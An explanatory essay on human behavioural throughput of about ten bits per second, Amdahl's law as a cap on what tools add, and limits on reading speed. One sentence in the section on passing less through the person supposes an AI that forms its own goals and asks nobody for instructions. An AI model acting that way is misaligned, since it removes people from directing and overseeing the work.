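# Human Processing Speed as a Limit on What Tools Can Add

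## How a slow mind could limit what tools add

Human processing speed is the rate at which people take in information, make choices and act on them. It could limit what tools add to human thinking because a person usually has to decide what the tool should do and then take in what it produces. A computer can search a million documents in a second, but its user needs about two minutes to read one page of what it finds.

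Suppose finding the right page by hand used to take an hour, and reading it takes two minutes. Search cuts the whole job from 62 minutes to about two, making it about thirty times faster. A search engine a thousand times faster than today's would save less than another second, because nearly all the remaining time is spent reading. The general question is whether people's slowness limits what they can gain from any tool in this way, and whether an AI model without that slowness could gain much more from existing tools.

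### Bits, entropy and behavioural throughput

Information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, provides a common unit for comparing a mind with a machine, the bit. One bit is the information someone gains by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true, so a fair coin toss yields one bit. A roll of a fair die has six equally likely outcomes and yields log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The result is between two and three bits because two yes/no questions can distinguish only four possibilities, while three can distinguish eight.

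Unequal odds bring the average down. Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to settle an uncertain outcome, given the probabilities of its possible values:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of outcome a, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because heads is expected and tails, which is more informative, is rare.

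Written English, like the bent coin, is partly predictable. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every point, each would carry 4.7 bits. But a reader who has seen "guess the next let" already knows that a t is coming, so the t carries almost no information. The neurobiologists Zheng and Meister (2024) demonstrate this with a similarly cut-off sentence in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They give the average for English as about one bit per character, a figure that goes back to Shannon's 1951 work.

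Behavioural throughput is the same idea with a person in place of the coin. It is the number of bits per second by which a person's task-relevant actions resolve uncertainty about what they will do. The restriction to a task is essential. Anyone who records a movement to the micron will find more entropy in it than someone who records it to the centimetre, so without a task the number could come out at almost anything. Zheng and Meister therefore fix the scale by what matters to the job. When a typist copies a manuscript, two different keys are two different actions, whereas striking a key in 91 milliseconds or in 92 makes no difference to the text and does not count. They then subtract the noise:

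I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done up to that moment. For example, a person might press a left or right button once a second to match a lamp that lights at random on the left or right. If they never err, an observer who sees the lamp can predict every press, so H(A|C) is zero and the throughput is one bit per second. If they press the wrong button one time in ten, the observer is left with 0.47 bits of uncertainty unrelated to the task, the same as for the bent coin, and the throughput falls to 0.53 bits per second.

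Across many tasks, human behaviour proceeds at roughly ten bits per second. Caltech, where Zheng and Meister work, announced this in *Thinking Slowly* as a measure of "the rate of human thought", and its magazine ran the story as *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. Both phrases overstate what was measured, which was choices that show in behaviour, not the contents of consciousness. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, notes that the data leave room for a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, and treats the size of any such stream as an open empirical question. Zheng and Meister are more sceptical and regard the common feeling that one's inner life is far richer than one's speech as an illusion. The dispute matters less for most tools than for brain implants. A thought that never reaches the hands or the voice cannot direct a search engine, but implant designers hope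 to pick up thoughts before any movement expresses them.

### The argument in five steps

Working memory is the few items a person can hold and manipulate in mind at once. The central bottleneck is the stage of human decision-making that seems to handle one choice at a time. One piece of evidence for it is the delay before people respond to the second of two competing tasks. The core reasoner is the part of a system that sets goals, chooses tools and judges results, and it can be a human mind or an AI model. Intelligence augmentation is the effort to raise human problem-solving ability with tools, notations, methods and training.

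The case for a cap on that programme, and for an AI model escaping it, runs as follows.

1. Someone has to direct a tool and take in its results before the tool is of any use.
2. A person does both through a slow stage that handles one choice at a time.
3. Better tools leave that stage as it was.
4. The gain that people get from better tools therefore levels off.
5. An AI model whose core reasoner is faster, or can run in many copies, would level off much later with the same tools.

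The argument starts from an old idea. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart traced a person's entire effect on the world to what they can send out through "limited motor channels". But step 1 is too strong as a claim about every tool, since a thermostat runs for years on one setting. How much a slow mind limits a tool depends on how much direction and reading a given amount of work requires. Two of the cases bear on this directly. In one, people direct AI agents, which are models that work towards a goal over many steps by calling tools. In the other, formal proof, a program checks the mathematics line by line and so takes over much of the reading.

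Step 2 is a claim about human beings that experimenters can test in a laboratory. The evidence includes the survey behind the ten-bit figure and research on reading, attention and working memory. Most of these data come from tasks with a clear criterion of success, such as copying a text or recalling a list, because throughput is hard to define without one. It is less certain how far the data apply to longer, open-ended thinking.

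The best-known statement of step 3 is in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, on the site Read the Sequences. Yudkowsky describes advances in science and technology as leading to further advances while the brain that produces them stays the same, "a protected interpreter, the human brain, running untouched in the background". Modern people have the same prefrontal cortex as the first farmers. Yudkowsky grants that writing and science changed how people think, but judges their effect on the brain itself to be comparatively shallow. This is an argument from history, and it would fail if someone found a way to alter the slow stage. Brain training and stimulant drugs are attempts to do that, while brain-computer interfaces are an attempt to move information into and out of the brain faster. Writing, diagrams and the work of Engelbart's own laboratory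 challenge step 3 differently, as attempts to change what the brain has to do rather than the brain itself.

That possibility also makes the move from step 3 to step 4 less secure. Bits measure uncertainty rather than value, so a manager who answers yes or no to a proposal they think equally likely to pass or fail supplies one bit whether the proposal is for a box of biscuits or a bridge. Jiang makes a similar point about language. A few words can call up a large body of shared knowledge, so two speakers can reach a rich understanding while exchanging little information. A person whose throughput never changes could therefore still achieve more with each choice. In large organisations, for example, a handful of decisions at the top can set thousands of people to work, though coordinating them takes effort.

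The usual support for step 5 is a list of differences between brains and computers. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Human working memory holds four or five chunks (groups of elements that a practised person stores and recalls as one item), and Bostrom expects digital minds to have room for more. Software can also be copied quickly and exactly, whereas every human is born helpless and has to learn from the beginning. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* gives a similar list, which includes copying and the transfer of skills among the advantages in cooperation.

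These are mostly facts about hardware and software in general. The ten-million-fold ratio between the speeds of a processor and a neuron doesn't measure relative thinking speed, because a language model needs a very large number of operations for each word it writes. The use of formal proof by people and AI models gives a more direct comparison, as do measurements of where language-model agents are slow.

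### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the exact form of the levelling-off in step 4. The part of a job that nobody speeds up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Engineers named the rule after Gene Amdahl, who defended the single processor in his 1967 paper *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* against the view that real advances would need many computers working together.

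The derivation takes three lines. Let a job take time T, and let a tool make a share p of that time s times faster. The rest of the job, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The new time is

T′ = (1 − p)T + pT/s

and the speed-up S is the old time divided by the new one. T cancels, which leaves

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

As the tool gets faster, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). If a person must do a tenth of a job, then p is 0.9 and no tool can make the whole job more than 1/0.1, or ten, times faster. A tool that does its part a hundred times faster makes the whole job 9.2 times faster, and making the tool another ten times faster raises that only to 9.9.

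| Share of the job that passes through a person | Tool 10 times faster | Tool 100 times faster | Tool 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| One tenth | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| One hundredth | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

The formula assumes that the person and the tool take turns. If the person can read one batch of results while the tool prepares the next, the job ends sooner. It still cannot end before the person finishes their tenth of the work, so the maximum speedup remains tenfold.

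It also assumes that the job stays the same size, which is more doubtful because people with better tools often take on bigger jobs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), an analysis of people who direct AI models, credits this counterpoint to the computer scientist John Gustafson, who made it in 1988. Suppose that directing and reading fill a tenth of the working day and the tool runs for the other nine tenths. If the tool becomes a hundred times faster, the same day holds 0.1 + 0.9 × 100, or about 90 times as much work as before. Amdahl's formula, which assumes a fixed job, gives a speedup of 9.2 times.

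The larger number holds only if the person's tenth does not grow with the output, and in Liang's model it does. Liang treats a task as a string of decisions, some of which are novel, meaning that the AI model cannot predict what the person wants. The fraction of novel decisions replaces 1 − p in Amdahl's formula. Each novel decision takes the person some effort to specify, and checking and correcting also grow with the task, so twice the task means twice the human effort. Liang says that this follows from the assumptions and calls it "essentially bookkeeping". Finding out whether a given kind of work fits Gustafson's assumption or Liang's requires measurement, and the answer probably differs between, say, compressing a million photographs and drafting a hundred contracts.

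Amdahl's law also applies to AI models working in teams. If agents can share four fifths of a code review but must do the rest in sequence, no number of copies will finish it more than five times faster. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a term for coordination overhead, which puts the speed-up strictly below Amdahl's figure. Under a simple assumption about the overhead each agent adds, adding agents to such a review stops helping at about five. This estimate is rough, but it is a reason to take step 5 literally, as claiming that an AI model would level off later rather than never.

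### Passing less through the person

The columns of the table show better tools, and the rows show different ways of arranging the job. With a tool a hundred times faster and a person's share of one tenth, making the tool another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up from 9.2 to 9.9. Keeping the original tool and cutting the person's share to one hundredth raises it to 50. The main way around this limit is therefore to redesign the job so that less of it passes through a person. In the search example, a program that shows only the relevant paragraph instead of the whole page might cut reading time from two minutes to twenty seconds.

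But the person no longer judges the text they skip, and has to trust whatever chose the paragraph. Liang points out that learning how far to rely on an AI model takes experience with its work, and that the experience needed grows with the amount of work.

One way to reduce the effort of checking is to have a machine do it. Programmers do this with automated tests and mathematicians with proof checkers, and where such checks exist, that effort can stop growing with the size of the output. A test can show that a program fails to do what its user asked for, but it doesn't reduce the work of deciding what to ask for.

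*Leverage Laws* (2026) assumes that two collaborators need less information to specify a task as they come to share more context. A long-serving assistant can act on "the usual, but for Thursday", while a new one would need a page of instructions. In Amdahl's terms, the shared context reduces the fraction of the job that passes through the employer, without making anyone faster.

An AI that learns during a task could reduce that share further. Liang considers the case where the chance of needing the person's input at the t-th decision falls as 1/t. The AI would then ask the person seven or eight questions in a task of a thousand decisions, and about fourteen in a task of a million. If it instead kept asking about one decision in ten, it would ask a hundred questions in the first task and a hundred thousand in the second. Liang considers such learning the most likely way for the model's central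 prediction to fail.

The last possibility, which Liang's model excludes, is an AI that forms its own goals and asks nobody for instructions. The person's share of the job would then be zero, but the person would no longer be the core reasoner, and any gain from the tools would be the AI's.

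## The survey that put human behaviour at ten bits per second

The claim that people direct tools and take in the results through a slow stage relies heavily on one paper, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, which Zheng and Meister published in the journal Neuron in December 2024. They ran no new experiments, but collected existing timings from most of a century of laboratory work, typing studies, memory contests and video games, and converted each into bits per second. Meister told The New York Times (2024) that the idea came from teaching an introductory neuroscience class, when he wanted to give students some basic numbers about the nervous system and found that nobody had established one for the speed of human behaviour.

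In most of the examples the performance is flawless, so the noise term H(A|C) in I = H(A) − H(A|C) is zero. The information rate is then H(A), the entropy of the actions, divided by the time taken. Zheng and Meister call many of their figures rough estimates, accurate to within about a factor of two.

### Typing, speech and the observer's predictions

An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute. At five characters per word, that is ten keystrokes a second, or ten bits per second at one bit per character. Most people type more slowly. The New York Times mentions a Finnish team that analysed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers and found an average of 51 words a minute, which by the same calculation is about four bits per second.

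The typist's score depends almost entirely on the figure of one bit per character, which varies with the text and with who or what is predicting it. H(A) is the uncertainty of an observer who has read everything typed so far but cannot see the manuscript. An observer who took all 26 letters to be equally likely would score the typist at 47 bits per second, while one who recognised the manuscript as a poem they knew by heart would give a score of nearly zero. In an experiment described in *Information Theory and Language*, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii had 683 people make more than 100,000 guesses at the next character of English texts. The guesses implied about 1.4 bits per character, or 1.22 when the researchers kept only the high-scoring trials. The best neural language models of the time achieved just above one bit. These figures would put the same typist at 14, 12 or a little over ten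 bits per second.

Better models keep lowering the figure. Shannon thought that uncertainty about the next character levelled off once a guesser had seen about a hundred characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) finds structure reaching much further back, and signs that a model becomes almost certain of some characters late in a long text. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) points out that a model's score equals the true entropy only if the model is an ideal predictor. Any weaker predictor overstates the entropy, and nobody knows how far below one bit the true value lies.

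To measure how much a person can process, it might be sensible to choose an observer who predicts the text about as well as the typist does. Typists seem to rely on prediction, because their speed drops sharply when they copy random characters. If ten bits per second were a fixed cap, they should type random letters, which carry 4.7 bits each, at about two a second instead of ten. Checking this would be a good test of the cap, but Zheng and Meister report only that the drop is steep, without giving a speed.

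The choice of observer also explains most of an apparent conflict over speech. At 160 words a minute, the recommended speed for narrating a presentation, the typist's method gives 13 bits per second. A study of recordings in 17 languages put speech at about 39. The rate was much the same in every language because speakers of faster languages pack fewer bits into each syllable, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a review of what language does to perception and thought. The figure of 13 assumes an observer who uses all the redundancy of English, while the figure of 39 comes from multiplying the number of syllables per second by the information in each, which leaves much of that redundancy in. A narrator gets through 13 characters a second, so 39 bits per second would be three bits per character, the figure for an observer who makes little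 use of context. Some of the difference may also come from pace, since 160 words a minute is chosen for the audience's comfort.

### Cubes, cards and binary digits

Random material avoids this difficulty because no observer can predict a fair shuffle, so the figures from puzzle and memory contests are the most reliable in the survey.

In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In January 2023 the American teenager Tommy Cherry did this in 12.78 seconds. He spent about 5.5 seconds inspecting the cube and the rest turning its faces. A cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so Cherry took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The paper misprints the exponent in 10¹⁹ as 16, but this does not affect the 65 bits.

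Zheng and Meister use the near-even split between looking and turning to answer the objection that people are slow only because their fingers are. If movement were the main obstacle, looking should have taken far less time than turning. The inference is reasonable but inconclusive, because a blindfolded solver also has to memorise the cube, and perhaps plan the solution, during the 5.5 seconds of looking. Perception alone might therefore be faster.

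"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" considers the memory problem by looking at contests in which people must hold the material for longer. In Speed Cards, competitors memorise the order of a shuffled deck and cannot start recalling it until five minutes after first seeing it. The number of possible orders is 52 factorial, or about 2²²⁶. The 2018 record-holder needed 12.74 seconds to memorise the deck, which gives 226/12.74, or 17.7 bits per second. In 5 Minute Binary, competitors memorise pages of ones and zeros, each worth one bit. The Mongolian champion Munkhshur Narmandakh recalled 1,467 digits after five minutes of study, or 4.9 bits per second.

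So the longer wait did not consistently slow the intake. But the card champion was more than three times as fast as the digit champion, though both memorised random material. The most likely reasons are that the card attempt lasted 13 seconds and the digit attempt five minutes, and that cards are easier to convert into the pictures that memory athletes use. Most of them imagine walking through a familiar place and leaving the items along the route. These are the best performances in the world by people with unusual training, and an ordinary person would be far slower at the same tasks.

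### Lamps, targets and video games

Psychologists began measuring human performance in bits soon after Shannon published his theory. In 1952 William Hick had volunteers press a key to match whichever of two to ten lamps lit up, and their reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment the next year. He expressed the choices in bits, which turned the curve into a straight line corresponding to a rate of about five bits per second. At that rate, each doubling of the number of equally likely lamps adds a fifth of a second, so going from two lamps to eight adds about 0.4 seconds. This is some of the best evidence that bits are a suitable unit for human choices, because reaction time rose linearly with the uncertainty rather than with the number of lamps.

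Paul Fitts applied the same idea to movement in 1954. His subjects moved their forearms back and forth between small targets as fast as they could. Fitts scored the difficulty of a movement as log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. A target one centimetre wide and 16 centimetres away scores log₂ 32, or five bits. In a short history of such laws, *Interactive Inference* (2025) gives the predicted time for a movement as its difficulty multiplied by an average time per bit. Practised subjects reached 10 to 12 bits per second in bursts of no more than twenty seconds.

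That figure agrees well with the typist's, but the bits measure different things. Fitts's bits describe how precisely the hand has to land. The subject goes back and forth between the same two targets, so an observer can always predict which one comes next. The agreement is therefore weaker support for a single limit than it looks.

The video-game figures are even less reliable. In Tetris, a player drops shapes into a well ten columns wide. Zheng and Meister take the T-shaped piece, allow it four orientations and nine positions, and treat the 36 placements as equally likely. They then multiply the information in each placement by the three or four pieces a second that the best players manage. They report about 7 bits per second, but log₂ 36 is 5.2 bits, so the rate should be 15 to 21. In StarCraft, a war game, professionals reach 1,000 actions a minute during intense fighting. Zheng and Meister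 assume one bit per action by analogy with English letters, without measuring the entropy of StarCraft play. They give the result as 16.7 bits per second in their text and 10 in their summary table. Neither game contradicts the general picture.

The fastest rates in the survey come from reading and from recognising pictures. In a 1956 experiment by George Sziklai, 50 people saw 16 line drawings for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one object, most recognised two, and one person named three. If each answer is one of a thousand possible nouns, it carries about ten bits, so two objects in half a second make 40 bits per second. But this counts only the time the drawings were on view. If a viewer spent another half-second working out what they had seen, the rate would be 20 bits per second.

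| Task | What the bits count | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choice reactions | Which of two to ten lamps lit up | About 5 |
| Typing from a manuscript | Ten characters a second, one bit each | 10 |
| Fitts's movements | Precision of the aim | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Narrated English | 160 words a minute, one bit per character | 13 |
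| StarCraft | 1,000 actions a minute, one bit each | 16.7 (10 in the authors' table) |
| Tetris | 36 placements, three or four a second | 15–21 (the authors give 7) |
| Memorising a card deck | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Characters covered, one bit each | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | Syllables a second times bits per syllable | 39 |
| Recognising drawings | One to three objects in half a second | 30–50 |

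The full range is about 5 to 50 bits per second. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives it as 5 to 20, which fits most of the tasks but leaves out the fastest. "Ten" is a round figure in the lower half of the full range. Older estimates were similar. In the 1980s, Manfred Zimmermann put conscious processing at no more than about 40 bits per second, an estimate that the science writer Tor Nørretranders popularised in his book *The User Illusion*.

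### A billion bits in, ten bits out

Zheng and Meister care more about the gap between this figure and what the senses collect than about the exact figure. They start with one cone, a cell in the eye that handles daylight and colour. Its voltage can vary over about 100 millivolts, with noise of about one millivolt, and can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for a noisy channel gives 20 × log₂(100²), or about 270 bits per second. The six million cones in one eye therefore give about 1.6 billion bits per second. Dividing this by the ten bits per second of behaviour gives, after rounding, a ratio of a hundred million to one. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister said that neuroscientists should give the ratio more attention.

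The numerator is easy to dispute. The survey's own estimate is at most 100 million bits per second for the optic nerve, since the retina compresses the picture before passing it on. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of about ten million for a human retina, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. Starting from that figure would reduce the ratio to about a million, which is still enormous.

A harder problem is that the two sides of the ratio are measured differently. The billion includes all the light the cones could register, while the ten includes only the information that matters to the task. If only the task-relevant information on the manuscript page were counted, the typist's input would also be about ten bits per second, and most of the ratio would disappear. That would still not explain why the brain works on one small task at a time when its input is so rich and a single cortical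 neuron can transmit about ten bits per second. The comparison is useful to tool designers because it places the limit downstream of the eyes, so a sharper screen gives the typist more visual detail but does not increase typing speed.

### Why the brain might be slow

Zheng and Meister consider several explanations for this low rate and find none sufficient. One is that neurons are noisy, so the brain must average over many to get a reliable signal. But a single optic nerve fibre can time the arrival of its preferred stimulus to within a millisecond, and single neurons in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey can. The brain also doesn't seem to keep many spare copies of its neurons. In the primate retina, only one cell of each type covers each point in the visual field, with little overlap.

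Another explanation is that the senses work in parallel while central decisions happen in series. The evidence includes the delay when two tasks compete and chess grandmasters' habit of considering candidate moves one at a time. Zheng and Meister accept that this difference explains much of the gap. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand parallel thoughts at ten bits each would make the discrepancy much smaller. But seriality only describes the slowness. It doesn't explain why a grandmaster cannot follow a hundred lines of play at once when doing so would win games.

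Psychologists usually answer that tasks compete for a limited central resource. Zheng and Meister object that nobody has said what the resource is, and that the known computations seem to need few neurons. A model circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many findings on how monkeys make simple decisions. AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, has 650,000 units, the equivalent of a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons for everything it does, and the human prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and control, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. By these numbers, the brain could run many decision circuits in parallel. The comparison assumes that flexible human decisions resemble the simple ones in the models, which is far from certain.

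Human thought may follow one path at a time because the first nervous systems evolved to steer an animal towards food, and an animal can only be in one place and move in one direction. Jiang adds a related idea from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki. Mammalian brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their rhythms run at similar frequencies, perhaps because the brain has to match the speed of muscles, whose contractile proteins are much the same across mammals. These ideas make a slow, serial brain less surprising, but they don't identify the circuit responsible. Muscles can also respond many times a second, so their speed alone would not produce a limit of ten bits per second.

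The survey tentatively suggests that the neurons are busy switching between tasks. Making a cup of tea involves some 45 short subtasks, and a driver's eyes constantly move between the road, the mirrors and the speedometer, each of which requires a different ten bits. Reconfiguring the brain that often might take a great deal of neural machinery. The survey calls part of this explanation very speculative. Most laboratory tasks have an animal repeat the same simple choice, so existing experiments could hardly have revealed such machinery if it exists.

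The cause of the limit matters to the argument about tools because training, a drug or an implant might overcome a limit whose mechanism is known. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that no amount of neural engineering may be able to get around the limit. Because the mechanism is unknown, both his view and the opposite one are guesses.

### Vivid vision and unconscious learning

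Zheng and Meister argue that the detail people seem to see in a single glance is mostly an illusion, which psychologists call subjective inflation. They are answering the common objection that a glance shows far more than ten bits. Sharpness and colour fall away a few degrees from the centre of gaze, but the whole scene feels sharp because any spot looks sharp when people look at it. A reader can check this by staring at one letter on a page and trying to name the letters on either side. Dinner guests also struggle to describe the table with their eyes closed.

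Zheng and Meister also estimate the information rate of photographic memory. An artist known for drawing cities after a helicopter flight might, on a generous count, reproduce 1,000 buildings in any of 1,000 styles. That is 10,000 bits from a 45-minute ride, or about four bits per second. The one published case that might exceed the usual range is a woman who reportedly fused two random-dot images she had seen on different days. Each had 10,000 dots and was shown for two minutes, which implies nearly 100 bits per second. They doubt this case because no supporting reports have appeared since 1970.

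A subtler objection is that information we don't notice still shapes the brain. The survey answers with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. Head movements varied the angle a little, so the kittens saw lines within a band of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180. Even if their brains absorbed the change perfectly, they learned log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The statistics of natural scenes are much the same all over the visual field, so the brain has little to learn about them.

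That answer works well for the statistics of scenes, but it explains less about other things people learn without trying, such as the grammar of a first language or their neighbours' faces. Zheng and Meister accept that an unconscious route past the limit is conceivable, but say nobody has convincingly proposed one. Their best-known corollary assumes that no such route exists. At ten bits per second, day and night, a century of experience comes to about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or four gigabytes, which would fit on a thumb drive.

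### The control of movement

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a rebuttal, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, as a Comment in Nature Neuroscience in July 2025. According to Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit appears to apply to deliberate cognition but not to the unconscious control of movement, and that this control uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information throughput. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He called the argument for ten bits per second "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

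The objection is fair even on Zheng and Meister's own definition. A passenger standing on a moving bus relies on small corrections at the ankles and hips, so a bit count for staying upright should include them. The survey has no such task. How high the rate would be is an open question, because it depends on how precise the corrections must be and how far the muscles move together. The paper's only comparable figure is for a tethered fly. Zheng and Meister calculated from published data that the force with which it turned to follow its moving surroundings carried 0.62 bits per second. That is low, but it covers one dimension of flight in an animal that could not move freely.

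Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts a number on the human body. Matt Angle's company, Paradromics, develops brain implants, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He takes 14 groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions, and samples them ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

The figure of 465 bits per second assumes that every joint could be in any position at every moment. In a real body, a joint's position nearly determines where it will be a tenth of a second later. If each joint stays put in 95% of these intervals and otherwise shifts to one of two neighbouring positions, the entropy per joint falls from 3.3 bits to 0.34, and the total falls to 47 bits per second. The total falls further after accounting for joints that move together, as the hips and knees do in walking, and further again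 after excluding movements that make no difference to the task. It also depends on how many positions each joint is assigned, which is arbitrary. With 20 positions instead of ten, the original 465 would be 605 for the same movements.

Angle uses the 465 figure to argue that the body could express far more than the mind ever uses it to express, not as a rival measure of throughput. His case for high-capacity implants rests on the user's experience. He imagines a carnival game in which a player shoots a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. The choice of hoop carries one bit. Finding the animal in the picture, judging the distance and making the throw involve much more, and for the player they are most of the fun. That is a good reason to want a rich interface with a robotic arm, but it does not change the estimate for deliberate choices.

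Whether a tool escapes the limit depends on which of its user's abilities it draws on. Someone typing a query into a search engine supplies deliberate choices, a few bits at a time. A violin or a scalpel also draws on practised control of the hands, so its user may well pass more than ten bits per second into it. Jiang makes the same distinction with the Rubik's cube. A skilled solver makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn, and the count leaves out the grip, force and corrections by touch that the solver manages without deliberate thought.

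### The work behind each choice

Every task in the table has a right answer that someone else has fixed, such as the next letter of a manuscript or the order of a deck of cards. People rarely use tools only for that kind of work. A novelist who finishes 1,000 words in a four-hour day produces about a third of a bit per second, roughly a thirtieth of the rate of a typist copying the same pages. The gap arises because the measure leaves out the thinking the novelist does between keystrokes, not because the novelist thinks thirty times more slowly.

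In chess, bits per second can be a poor measure of the quality of thought. If a position allows 32 legal moves, choosing one conveys at most five bits. A beginner who moves after two seconds then scores up to 2.5 bits per second, while a grandmaster who thinks for ten minutes scores less than 0.01. Similarly, AlexNet processes an image of 1.2 million bits to produce a label worth only ten bits.

Ten bits per second therefore limits how quickly a person can tell a machine which of many possibilities they want. The quality of the choice depends on the work done before it, and a tool can do some of that work. A chess program that pointed out a trap would improve the grandmaster's move, but the bit rate would be the same if the grandmaster still took ten minutes to choose it.

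## Limits on reading, attention and working memory

The ten-bit survey measured how fast people express choices. Before choosing, a tool user usually has to read what the tool produced, deal with anything else that needs a response, and hold the options in mind. Psychologists have measured limits on all three abilities, and people have tried to overcome each limit.

### Fixations, saccades and 238 words a minute

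A reader's eyes move along a line in jumps called saccades. Between jumps they rest on one spot for about 200 to 250 milliseconds, which is called a fixation. Each saccade moves the eyes seven to nine characters ahead and takes 20 to 50 milliseconds, during which the reader takes in nothing useful. The eyes have to keep moving because only the fovea, which covers the central two degrees of the visual field, gives sharp vision. *Parafoveal processing in reading* (Schotter, Angele and Rayner, 2011) gives an example in which three characters of print fill one degree, so the sharp region is about six characters wide.

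Readers also take in some information from the blurrier region around the small area they see sharply. In some experiments, a computer tracks a reader's eyes and replaces a word while they are jumping towards it. Readers generally don't notice the swap, but they spend longer on the new word if the old one was unrelated to it. They must therefore have begun processing the old word before looking straight at it. This early processing helps them skip about 30% of words, mostly short or predictable ones.

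The best estimate of the resulting speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies covering 18,573 people. Adults reading silently in English averaged 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, which has shorter words. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. Textbooks had long given 300 as the norm, partly based on a table of ten skilled readers who seem to have been MIT undergraduates. Even 238 may be high for the general population, because most of the participants were university students. In one study, students averaged 248 words a minute and a community sample averaged 218.

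At five characters a word and one bit per character, the convention used for the typist, 238 words a minute is about 20 bits per second. Counting the spaces would raise this to about 24. Zheng and Meister got 28 to 45 bits per second by dividing seven to nine letters by the length of one fixation. Their calculation leaves out the time the eye takes to jump between fixations, and the 10 to 15% of jumps that go backwards. Suppose a fixation lasts 225 milliseconds and a jump of eight characters takes 25. Dividing eight characters by the fixation time alone gives 36 characters per second, and including the jump lowers this to 32. If one jump in eight goes back by the same distance, eight fixations and jumps take two seconds and gain 48 characters, or 24 a second. With a space after each five-letter word, that is 240 words a minute, very close to Brysbaert's average. Xie and Alanwar cite a separate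 estimate of about 18 bits per second for text.

Reading pace seems to depend more on understanding language than on seeing it. In 1982 the reading researcher Ronald Carver presented short passages in speech or print at rates from about 80 to 500 words a minute. The amount people understood per minute peaked at about 300 words a minute in both cases. Brysbaert notes that other experiments found lower optimal rates for speech, but *A Lingering Question Addressed* found that people's reading rate and their most efficient listening rate are highly similar. If eye movements set the pace of reading, listening would be unlikely to have nearly the same limit.

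### Speed reading and one-word displays

Keith Rayner and four colleagues reviewed decades of research on reading in 2016 and found that people who read faster understand less, although speed-reading courses promise to multiply reading speed without any loss of understanding. Apps such as Spritz are meant to avoid this trade-off by flashing one word at a time in the same place, so that the eyes needn't move. But eye movements take up no more than a tenth of reading time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find*. By Amdahl's law, removing them would multiply reading speed by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which would take the average reader from 238 words a minute to about 264.

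One-word displays also stop readers from looking back. Mikulak's *Don't Believe What You Read Only Once* describes an experiment in which 40 students read sentences on a screen. In some sentences, each word turned into a row of Xs as soon as the student's eyes left it. Students understood these sentences less well, and the loss was similar for straightforward and ambiguous ones. With normal text, students who looked back understood about as much as those who didn't, presumably because they went back only when they had missed something.

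A result more favorable to the apps comes from *RSVP Reading on a Smart Watch* (Gannon, He and colleagues, 2016), which found that one-word display was faster than ordinary text with no loss of comprehension, though readers strongly preferred the ordinary text. A watch can show very little text at once, so the result may not apply to a page or a monitor. One-word captions did worse than a single line in *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025), a study of captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing students. The best combination of speed and comprehension came from a karaoke-style display, which guides the reader through a longer stretch of text.

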